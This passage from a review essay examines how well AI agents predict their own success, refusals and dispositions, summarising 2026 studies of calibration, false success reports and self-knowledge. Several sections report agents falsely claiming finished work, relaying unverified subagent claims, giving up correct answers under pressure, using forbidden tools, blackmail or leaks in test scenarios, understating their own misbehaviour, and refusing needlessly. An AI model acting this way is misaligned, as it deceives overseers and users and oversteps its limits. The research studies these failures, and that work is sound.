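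Hunting for bugs lowered all three models' forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them by about the same amount whether the fix worked or not, so it didn't help tell working fixes from failed ones. Simply rescaling the forecasts from ordinary reviews did far better, cutting the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, those forecasts barely separate successes from failures, so the corrected ones must mostly lie near 35%, much like agent A's.

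Asking several models did not protect against wrong predictions either. Before starting, all three models agreed on whether the fix would probably work for 87% of tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between 0.85 for the research agents and 0.51 to 0.58 for the software reviewers. A research agent that has found a possible headmaster can check him against every clue in the question. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read code but not run it, so they could easily miss a fault that a test would have exposed. A contract summary is probably closer to the software case, since a fluent summary can look right even if it misstates the clause.

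### Results from the second half of 2026

Those experiments used older models, but overconfidence persists in newer ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a forecast for each problem, then worked on them for up to three weeks. The researchers removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved, badly stated or answered only through a loophole in the wording.

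The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 open problems (10%), with computer-checked proofs. The forecasts had averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions. Their Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The forecasts did contain information about which problems were easier. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems with forecasts below 70% and 6 of the 26 with higher forecasts. The AUROC was 0.71, which is a rough figure because there were only nine successes. The successes were also not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. A mathematician could still save time by starting with the problems that had the highest forecasts.

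The way the model chose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. If forecasts contain errors, picking problems with high forecasts favours those whose chances were overestimated. A planner that asks 20 contract agents for their chances of success and hires the one with the highest number makes the same mistake, because it favours agents that overestimate themselves.

Comparing numbers from different agents is also risky because models can overestimate their success by different amounts. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer's terminal. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 to 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both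 forecast an 88% success rate, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An A2A card does not have to name the model behind an agent, so a planner may not know how much to deduct from the agent's forecast.

Agents usually report in words whether a job succeeded, and callers often act on that report without checking it. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models wrote code to make a robot handle objects, with 75 attempts for each set-up. Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus did so in 34% or 27%, depending on the software around it. Of Astra's 57 claims of success, 54 were true, compared with 36 of 49 and 30 of 41 for Opus. A claim of success is therefore some evidence that the job succeeded, and much stronger evidence when it comes from Astra, partly because Astra failed less often.

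Other tests have found higher rates of false success. *AppWorld*, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, records what changed in each app's database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents designed to announce when they were done claimed success in 75.8% of the AppWorld tasks they failed. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models. It was higher on easier tasks, where agents tended to announce success after very little exploration.

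Many false reports come from agents checking too little of their work. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent had to give every database table the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped some tables that the tests didn't cover. Overstated success made up 69% of the false claims in that study.

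Agents can also pass on such reports from other agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If Harrow's agent had another agent resolve the cross-references in a lease, the planner might receive that agent's claim of success as if it were Harrow's.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

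Developers may be able to reduce models' overconfidence through training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, attribute part of it to the usual practice of scoring answers only as right or wrong. If admitting ignorance scores no better than a wrong answer, guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded honest forecasts instead. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to state at every step its confidence c that the whole task would succeed. Part of its reward was

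1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the true chance is 30%. Stating 0.9 earns 0.99 when the task succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, which averages 0.43. Stating 0.3 earns 0.51 or 0.91, which averages 0.79, and no other figure does better. This differs from the dollar contracts, where an agent needed only to be on the right side of a cut-off.

Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts in a simulated household, text adventure and online shop. Its forecasts became better at separating successes from failures, rising from near chance to an AUROC of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 respectively. But a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In the household and the text adventure, a caller could have predicted success better with this formula than by asking the agent. With the effect of steps and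 length removed, the trained model's forecasts still scored above chance, at 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's forecasts were close to chance.

In a further experiment, the model trained on its own live attempts in the household setting. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed about as many tasks as before. From the first step, the trained agent could predict to some extent which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

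The first ability helps a planner decide whether to send Harrow a scanned lease. The second would help the planner decide whether to accept the summary Harrow returns, but training has so far improved the second ability little. The experiment used a small, old model in simple settings, with only one training run for each version of the reward, so larger models may learn more.

This kind of training also has to happen before the planner queries the agent. The planner can't see whether it did, or whether the operator has since told the agent to answer "95%" to every query.

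### Predicting refusals

A caller may also want to know what an agent will refuse to do. The planner loses time if Harrow's agent refuses a harmless lease, and it may rely on the agent to refuse something dangerous. Hu and colleagues treat needless refusals as another kind of miscalibration, in which a model overestimates the probability of harm.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote or collected 300 requests on ten sensitive subjects, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then responded to the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction. Partial refusals counted as refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly in 95.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 93.0%, GPT-5.2 in 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B in 80.0%.

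Accuracy mixes up discrimination with a general lean towards one answer, so Gondil separated them with a method from psychology. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)],

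where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%.

A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and a bias of 0. A second model that predicts refusal far more readily, with a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 30%, has a d′ of 2.05 + 0.52, or about 2.6, so it discriminates just as well. But its bias is −0.76, where a negative number means a lean towards predicting refusal. If both models refuse one request in five, the first predicts correctly 90% of the time and the second only 76%.

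Llama's result follows this pattern. Its d′ of 3.29 was about as high as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but with a bias of −0.86 it predicted many refusals that did not happen. GPT-5.2 had the lowest d′, at 2.40. Its figures correspond to a hit rate of about 85% and a false alarm rate of about 8%.

### Near the boundary

The overall accuracy figures depend heavily on easy requests. Gondil sorted the requests by how often each model refused them and found much lower accuracy on those that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

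| Share of phrasings the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 96.5% | 100% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Some of this fall is unavoidable. Each request had three phrasings, and the model refused each request in the second row once and answered it twice. A predictor that gave the same answer for all three phrasings could be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 about matched that limit. The Claude models did somewhat better, so they must have used some information in the wording. The middle rows also contain few requests, between 18 and 75 for each model.

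With three phrasings per request, the possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so almost no request would fall between 40% and 60% however the models behaved. Gondil found almost none there and takes this as a sign that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous, but the three phrasings alone would explain the gap. Repeating each request many times would show how often models waver.

For some models, stated confidence helped show which predictions were reliable. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence for 85% of requests, and those predictions were right 98.3% of the time. A caller could accept those predictions and send the other requests to a person. The same rule would fail with Llama, which was right only 76.3% of the time at its highest confidence. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence for 80% of its wrong predictions, so a caller would have had no warning of those errors.

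The way researchers count partial refusals changes the results even more. If Harrow's agent summarised a lease but left out the clause about a lawsuit, Gondil's main analysis would count this as a refusal. When only complete refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%. Llama tends either to answer or to refuse outright, whereas GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often do part of what a user asks. A prediction that an agent will refuse is therefore of limited use until both sides agree on whether partial refusals count.

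Models may also predict accurately with little self-knowledge, and Gondil did not compare their predictions with a generic baseline. The harm levels Gondil assigned to the requests give a rough idea of how accurate such a baseline might be. Models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. If they also answered all the safer requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, predicting refusals only for the two most harmful levels would be right about 93% of the time, the same as Claude Sonnet 4's own predictions.

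All the requests were single messages without an operator's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, described above, adding instructions cut harmful answers by a factor of eleven, so a model's predictions about its behaviour without instructions may not hold for an agent built on it. A long conversation could also change its behaviour.

### Lists of things a model will refuse

A refusal entry on an agent card would have to cover requests that nobody has made yet, so a model would have to do more than predict its response to one sentence. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested four models on policies of this kind. Each model described its policy for 45 categories of potentially harmful request, including any exceptions and whether the framing of a request mattered. The instructions warned that a test would follow. Mittal used another prompt to sort each policy into a type,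 such as "always refuses" or "refuses unless certain conditions hold".

The models then responded to 450 requests from those categories and 9,000 reworded versions, some of which used misspellings, dialect or other languages. The test also included some harmless requests that sounded suspicious. The consistency score is the share of responses that matched the stated policy, averaged over the categories.

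| Model | Categories it claimed always to refuse | Categories with no usable policy | Consistency score | Refused, original wording | Refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

In most of the mismatches, the model answered a request from a category it had listed as always refused. These mismatches are the dangerous kind for a caller who uses the list as a safeguard. In the categories Llama had listed this way, it refused only 21% of requests on average.

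Some of the inconsistency comes from the category names. DeepSeek said it would always refuse "religious proselytizing" but complied with all ten original requests in that category, including by writing a friendly Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The model may have taken the label to mean pressuring people to convert, in which case its policy and its behaviour could both be reasonable. But a caller reading "no religious proselytizing" on an agent card would face the same ambiguity and have no list of test requests to resolve it.

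Mittal acknowledges that the questions may also have pushed the models to state firmer rules than they otherwise would. Because reworded requests outnumbered the originals by twenty to one, the scores mostly measure whether models still refuse when a request is reworded. That is a fair way to test a rule containing the word "always", but it is harsh if the caller expects ordinary English.

o4-mini's score, the best, also deserves less weight. The model gave no usable policy for 13 categories, and in the published example it would not describe its rule on hate speech. GPT-4o, which Mittal used to check the sorting, rated another 13 of o4-mini's policies as too vague to test. Some of o4-mini's refusals also came from a filter run by Microsoft's Azure service, which blocked requests before the model could respond. Those refusals protect a caller who reaches the model through Azure, but an operator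 running the same model without the filter could not count on them.

All four models are now old. Newer ones may describe their policies more accurately, but an operator can't assume so. If Harrow asked its model what it refuses and copied the reply onto the card, the entry would look like a specification even though Harrow had tested none of it.

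## Experiments comparing what models say they would do with what they do

The planner may need to know how Harrow's agent generally behaves, not only whether it will misread one lease or refuse one request. For example, it may need to know whether the agent flags an ambiguous clause or guesses, and whether it stands by a correct summary when a supplier's lawyer disputes it. An A2A card has no field for such dispositions, and Harrow may never have measured them, so the planner may only be able to ask the agent itself.

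Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing a model's stated principle with the one that governs its choices in detailed scenarios. Researchers have since made many such comparisons, with conflicting results. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a model's statement can match its behaviour without drawing on any information specific to that model.

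### Why a match is not enough

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) illustrates the problem with a test of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. The model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of several dozen academic subjects, and after each answer the user insisted that a different option was right. For each subject, the researchers recorded the share of correct answers that the model gave up, and asked it how often it would change its answer in 100 such situations. Llama predicted 0% for every subject.

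The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation is +1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Constant predictions, such as Llama's, counted as 0. If a model gives way in 10% of cases on law, 30% on history and 50% on physics, predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% would have a correlation of +1, although all three are far too low. A model with a high correlation can therefore predict fairly well which subjects it gives way on more often, but the rates it predicts may still be wrong.

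Llama did better when it saw the exact questions and predicted its response to each one. Across 23 subjects, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour was +0.20. The average rate at which other models gave way predicted Llama's behaviour better, at +0.37, and can be calculated without asking Llama anything. Models apparently tend to give way on the same subjects, so Llama could have got some of its predictions right by knowing how AI assistants generally behave, without any knowledge specific to itself.

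A generic baseline predicts a model's behaviour from what AI systems in general do, without asking that model about itself. A self-report, including one about preferences, shows self-knowledge only if it predicts something that the baseline does not. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose. The models tended to favour technical jobs over real estate work, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. A model that claimed to prefer explaining concepts would probably be right, but the claim would not show self-knowledge, because the baseline already predicts that preference.

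### Nine behaviours, twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar ran the largest comparison so far that includes such baselines. They tested nine models from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized, and the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were among the most capable available at the time. Each of these three was tested once without reasoning and once with a little, which made 12 entries in total. The study compared 15 ways of predicting how often each model would behave in a certain way in a given situation.

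The researchers tuned their prompts on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the rest of the data once. Nine of their 13 expectations held in full, one held in part and three failed. The table gives the average correlations on this final test for four of the methods.

| Behaviour | Asked about itself, from a description | Shown the exact questions, asked about itself | Shown the exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | Other models' measured behaviour |
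|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring some demographic groups | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Giving up a correct answer | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
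| Handing that customer to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

Self-reports based on a description of the situation barely correlated with behaviour (+0.04). Showing models the exact questions raised the correlation to +0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour at least as well (+0.28). The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance, but if models had useful knowledge of themselves, their answers about themselves should have been clearly better predictors.

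The models' predictions also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. When the models had seen the exact questions, their predictions correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. In an earlier check on exam subjects, five other models each predicted Llama 3.3's accuracy better than Llama 3.3 did.

When other models have taken the same test, their measured behaviour (+0.53) is a better guide to what a model will do than the model's own account. A self-report does not have to match that figure, because such test results are not always available. A planner that wants to know how readily Harrow's agent gives way to an angry lawyer would learn more from published tests of similar agents than from asking the agent itself.

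### Where there was something to know

Models can know something about themselves beyond the general pattern only if they differ from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of each behaviour that is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates. The ceiling c is the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect, which is below 1 because rates measured on a few dozen cases are noisy. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the behaviour is specific to the model.

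The specific share was only about 4% for exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard. A failure to show self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. The share was about 97% for breaking an airline's rules. In that test, the model worked as a booking agent under a 1,300-word policy while a simulated customer kept demanding something the policy forbade. Other models' behaviour did not help predict which demands a model would give in to, so a model that knew itself could have done far better than the baseline. The self-reports reached +0.01, or +0.11 when the models saw how the conversation began.

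The airline result is weak evidence because it covers only seven situations, and a model may be unable to foresee how a long conversation will go. The test of demographic bias is more convincing because it covered 33 situations, each decision took a single message, and about three quarters of the behaviour was specific to the model. Models made yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole for applicants who differed in age, sex and race. The question about the model itself scored no higher than the question about AI agents in general, with both at +0.26.

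After the researchers subtracted what other models' behaviour could predict, the answers based on the exact questions still had a small correlation with behaviour (+0.12), mostly from the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. This could reflect slight self-knowledge, or it could come from a careful reading of the questions, which would help predict any model's behaviour.

Access to past results helped too, whether the model being predicted or another model read them. Models that saw their own measured rates in some situations predicted their rates in the remaining ones at +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28. In a separate check, six models did no better with their own records than with each other's. The planner can therefore give a log of how Harrow's agent has handled ambiguous clauses to any capable model, and gains nothing by having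 Harrow's agent interpret it.

### The flattering bias

Models give more favourable answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, they estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower on average than the rate for AI agents in general. After they saw the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own accuracy to be 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted that self-reports would be too low, but they added the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the test results, so that comparison deserves a little more caution.

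The clearest case is a test in which the model could do its job with either a safe tool or an equally effective forbidden one, and came under growing pressure to use the forbidden one. All 12 model configurations predicted that they would never use it. Three of them, GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, never did. The other nine used it 42% of the time on average.

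A planner that received the answer "never" from all 12 entries could not have identified the three for which it was true. Mittal's market for agents fails in the same way when strong and weak operators both write "expert" on their cards. The case also shows a limit of scoring by correlation, which requires behaviour that varies. The researchers had to leave out the three entries that never misbehaved, so those entries got no credit for predicting their behaviour correctly.

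Part of the bias comes from how models interpret the question. When asked whether they would do something, models tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", which becomes a prediction of exactly 0%. When the same question is about AI agents in general, they tend to estimate how often agents do it. In 27% of paired answers to the same test question, models predicted exactly 0% for themselves and a higher figure for AI agents in general, while the reverse happened in 3%. So when the planner asks Harrow's agent how often it guesses at ambiguous clauses, the answer may be closer to a promise not to guess than to an estimate of how often it does.

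Explaining the test more fully can make the denials stronger. Given a general description of the test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose high-scoring wrong answers 75% of the time. When the description made explicit that this meant giving an answer it believed to be wrong in order to earn points, its prediction fell to 0%.

The gap ranged from 6 to 32 points across the six evaluations, so the planner can't correct for the bias by adding 15 points to an agent's reports. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking the agent about AI agents in general rather than about itself, which removes much of the bias without reducing accuracy.

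### Newer models and the study's limits

The most capable models in the study were no better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the average correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for these models than for the smaller ones, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When the models could see the exact questions, the correlations were 0.36 for the most capable models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. Reasoning improved these predictions for two of the three models, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. They seem to have learned more about how AI assistants behave, but not about how their own behavior differs.

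Self-reports may still improve modestly as models become more capable. Across all 12 entries, models that scored higher on exam questions tended to give somewhat better self-reports, though with so few entries this could be chance. The study also predates the strongest current models and used reasoning only at low effort.

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge other limits. They used nine public evaluations, and long agent tasks were too expensive to repeat often. Their controls cannot detect whether a model recognised a test and behaved better because of it. Their estimate of what is specific to a model depends on which other models they compare it with. A single percentage cannot express a conditional answer such as "only if the user claims to be an expert".

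The experiments also could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. A trial with six models used a method that pollsters use for embarrassing questions, in which the model reports only how many items on a list it would do, not which ones. This gave any model that was hiding accurate knowledge a way to reveal it without an open admission, but the answers had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. That is what ignorance would produce, but a model that misreports consistently would produce the same result.

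### Substitute scenarios

A caller that distrusts self-reports might instead observe how the model behaves in invented situations. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 short scenarios from the description of each situation, ran each scenario twice and used the observed rate as the prediction. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its average correlation was only +0.14. When they also showed GPT-5.5 some of the real test questions to make the scenarios more realistic, the average correlation was +0.11.

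The scenarios worked well for one evaluation, on blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, where they reached +0.56. Here too, scenarios written from a bare description, which presented the decisive choice directly, did better than those based on the real prompts. The latter reproduced the inbox full of emails but usually left out whatever had pushed models into misbehaving. In some of the original scenarios about letting someone die, models misbehaved up to 85% of the time, yet they behaved well in nearly all the imitations. Sample leases that look just like the planner's own could mislead it in the same way if they lack the ambiguities that make the agent guess.

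### Training on a model's own record

Developers might try to give models the self-knowledge they lack. Blandfort and Pawar measured how inclined each of four models was to agree with statements simply because agreeing meant answering "yes". They then trained each model to predict its own rates of answering "yes". All four became better at predicting these rates for categories of statement that the training had left out. The correlation between Llama's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

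The training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Llama's inclination to say "yes" shifted by 27 percentage points on average, and the inclination of Gemma, a Google model, shifted by 5. The training record describes the model before training, so a developer has to measure the trained model again to check whether its self-reports are accurate. If they aren't, more training could shift the behaviour again.

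Some of the apparent gains had nothing to do with self-knowledge. After training, Llama's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22. But the training also made Llama behave more like other models, which improved predictions of its behaviour from theirs by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect self-knowledge. The other evaluations showed no consistent gain.

The researchers also tried a different kind of training, using 30,000 examples to teach models to predict some feature of their next response to a prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 46% to 74%, while the average correlation for its self-reported dispositions went only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but have not tested, that what a model is about to write may already be present in its internal calculations as it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect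 that information to an answer. A rate over hundreds of situations is not present in any single calculation, so the model would have to memorise it as a separate fact.

### Questionnaires

Other researchers have given models personality questionnaires. The planner could use the results if they showed which of 20 contract agents was the most cautious. Most of these studies used questionnaires designed for people, which leaves open whether models describe themselves badly or human traits don't fit them.

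In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about AI models' behavior, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers were very consistent and could be grouped into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

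| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
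| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The human raters and the AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched either set of ratings. The average correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so even a moderate average correlation is unlikely. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 71% of the highest value possible given the noise in the human ratings. But with only 25 models, even that could be chance, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

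Guardedness is the trait that matters most to the planner. Human raters were also most consistent about it, which suggests real differences between models, but the models' self-reports did not match those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with AI ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A developer that used only language models as judges might have published the descriptions as accurate. Contreras treats the difference between the correlations as suggestive, since it rests on a single statistical test that only just reached significance.

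In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned 155 statements from human questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into claims about the advice a model gives. To compare each claim with the model's behaviour, they wrote scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking, while all ten people who judged the scenario said to wait.

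Taubenfeld and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour using only scenarios on which people were divided, because a model might reasonably depart from its usual tendency when one answer is plainly right. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch may be smaller than it appears, because the middle of a seven-point scale need not correspond to recommending impulsive actions half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait also often did not show more of it than models that rated themselves lower, a finding that does not depend on how the two scales correspond.

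### Stated preferences that do show up in behaviour

Some experiments have found clear links between what models say they like and what they do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send money to various recipients with a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times they tried before giving up. All the models tried more times for recipients they favoured. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the most when they could choose the recipient. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and it used fewer than 20 recipients.

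In a larger experiment, models had to settle an argument between friends by picking one of two leisure activities at random. In separate conversations, the models had rated how much they liked each of 100 activities. Their choices correlated with these ratings, at about 0.8 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. The correlation disappeared when the models had a coin-flipping tool. Some of the correlation may reflect what the models thought was good for the users. When Betley and colleagues allowed for this, it stayed near 0.5 for GPT-5.5 but fell to 0.14 for Opus 4.8, a correlation that could be due to chance.

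Preferences seem to have less influence on the quality of a model's work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) summarises a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. The study found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

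Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models chose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, consistently enough that a ranking fitted to their choices predicted 94% of further ones. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. AI judges that didn't know the prize preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

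### How the results fit together

Models have stable tendencies, so random behaviour doesn't fully explain their weak self-reports. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other factors. A simple formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones. The factor that the model named as most important had the most weight in the formula only 61% of the time. Guessing among the factors that favoured the chosen option would also have done fairly well, since there were at most three of them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in games about sharing resources. Preferences measured with standard economic tests did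 not consistently predict how models played, but play in one game helped predict play in another.

Differences in how specific the questions were explain part of the conflict. Gondil's models could usually predict whether they would refuse a particular request, while the models in Contreras's study could not describe how guarded they were in general. A model can answer the first kind of question by considering the request in front of it, but the second requires estimating its average behaviour over requests it hasn't seen. The planner should therefore show Harrow's agent an actual clause and ask what it would do with it, though the flattering bias may affect that answer too.

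The result can also depend on whether a study compares situations for one model or compares different models. Suppose agent X says it gives way in 5% of disputes over leases and 15% of disputes over patents, when the true rates are 30% and 50%. Agent Y says 15% and 25%, and the true rates are 10% and 20%. Both correctly report giving way more often on patents, so a study of either agent alone would find that its statements fit the pattern of its behavior. But a planner that compared the two agents' statements would choose X, which gives way far more often. Betley and colleagues found their links within single models, while Contreras compared models with each other, so both results can be right.

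Wording can also change the answer. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' answers had a correlation of +0.22 with their behaviour when they were asked which of two situations would make a behaviour more likely, which does not let them deny everything, and +0.04 when they were asked for a rate. When one prompt used slang and remarked that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick admitted to using the forbidden tool, and the correlation between its answers and its behaviour was +0.47. The same prompt failed with the other models. Contreras found that direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders. *Alignment Revisited* dropped Claude from part of its analysis because the model stayed neutral when asked for its principles. An operator that can try several wordings could therefore publish whichever answer looks best.

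Many of the positive results also lack a generic baseline. Blandfort and Pawar make this criticism of earlier work on both sides, including Slama's study. Betley and colleagues were measuring bias, not self-knowledge, and their correlations don't show whether GPT-5.5's ratings of the leisure activities would have predicted Claude's picks equally well. Some of the preferences are certainly shared, since every model they tested refused to send money to a charity linked to Hamas. Knowing about a shared preference can still help a planner that has already hired Harrow's agent and wants to know what to watch for, but it doesn't help a planner choose among 20 agents, because the same statement would be true of all of them.

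## Whether models have special access to facts about themselves

Going by most experiments so far, the planner could have learned as much about Harrow's agent by asking another model as by asking the agent itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that when a model and an outside model were both given the first model's past results, the outside model predicted the first model's behaviour better. If an outsider with a model's record can always work out whatever the model knows about itself, the only advantage of asking an agent about itself is that it is quicker than gathering its record.

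The testimony would be worth more if the agent could draw on its own internal states, which the planner cannot see. Philosophers call this privileged access. People know whether they are hungry without looking for signs of it, while everyone else has to judge from their behaviour or take their word for it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version for language models. A model has privileged access to a fact if it can access that fact through its internal states, while an observer who sees only its input and output text cannot reliably recover it.

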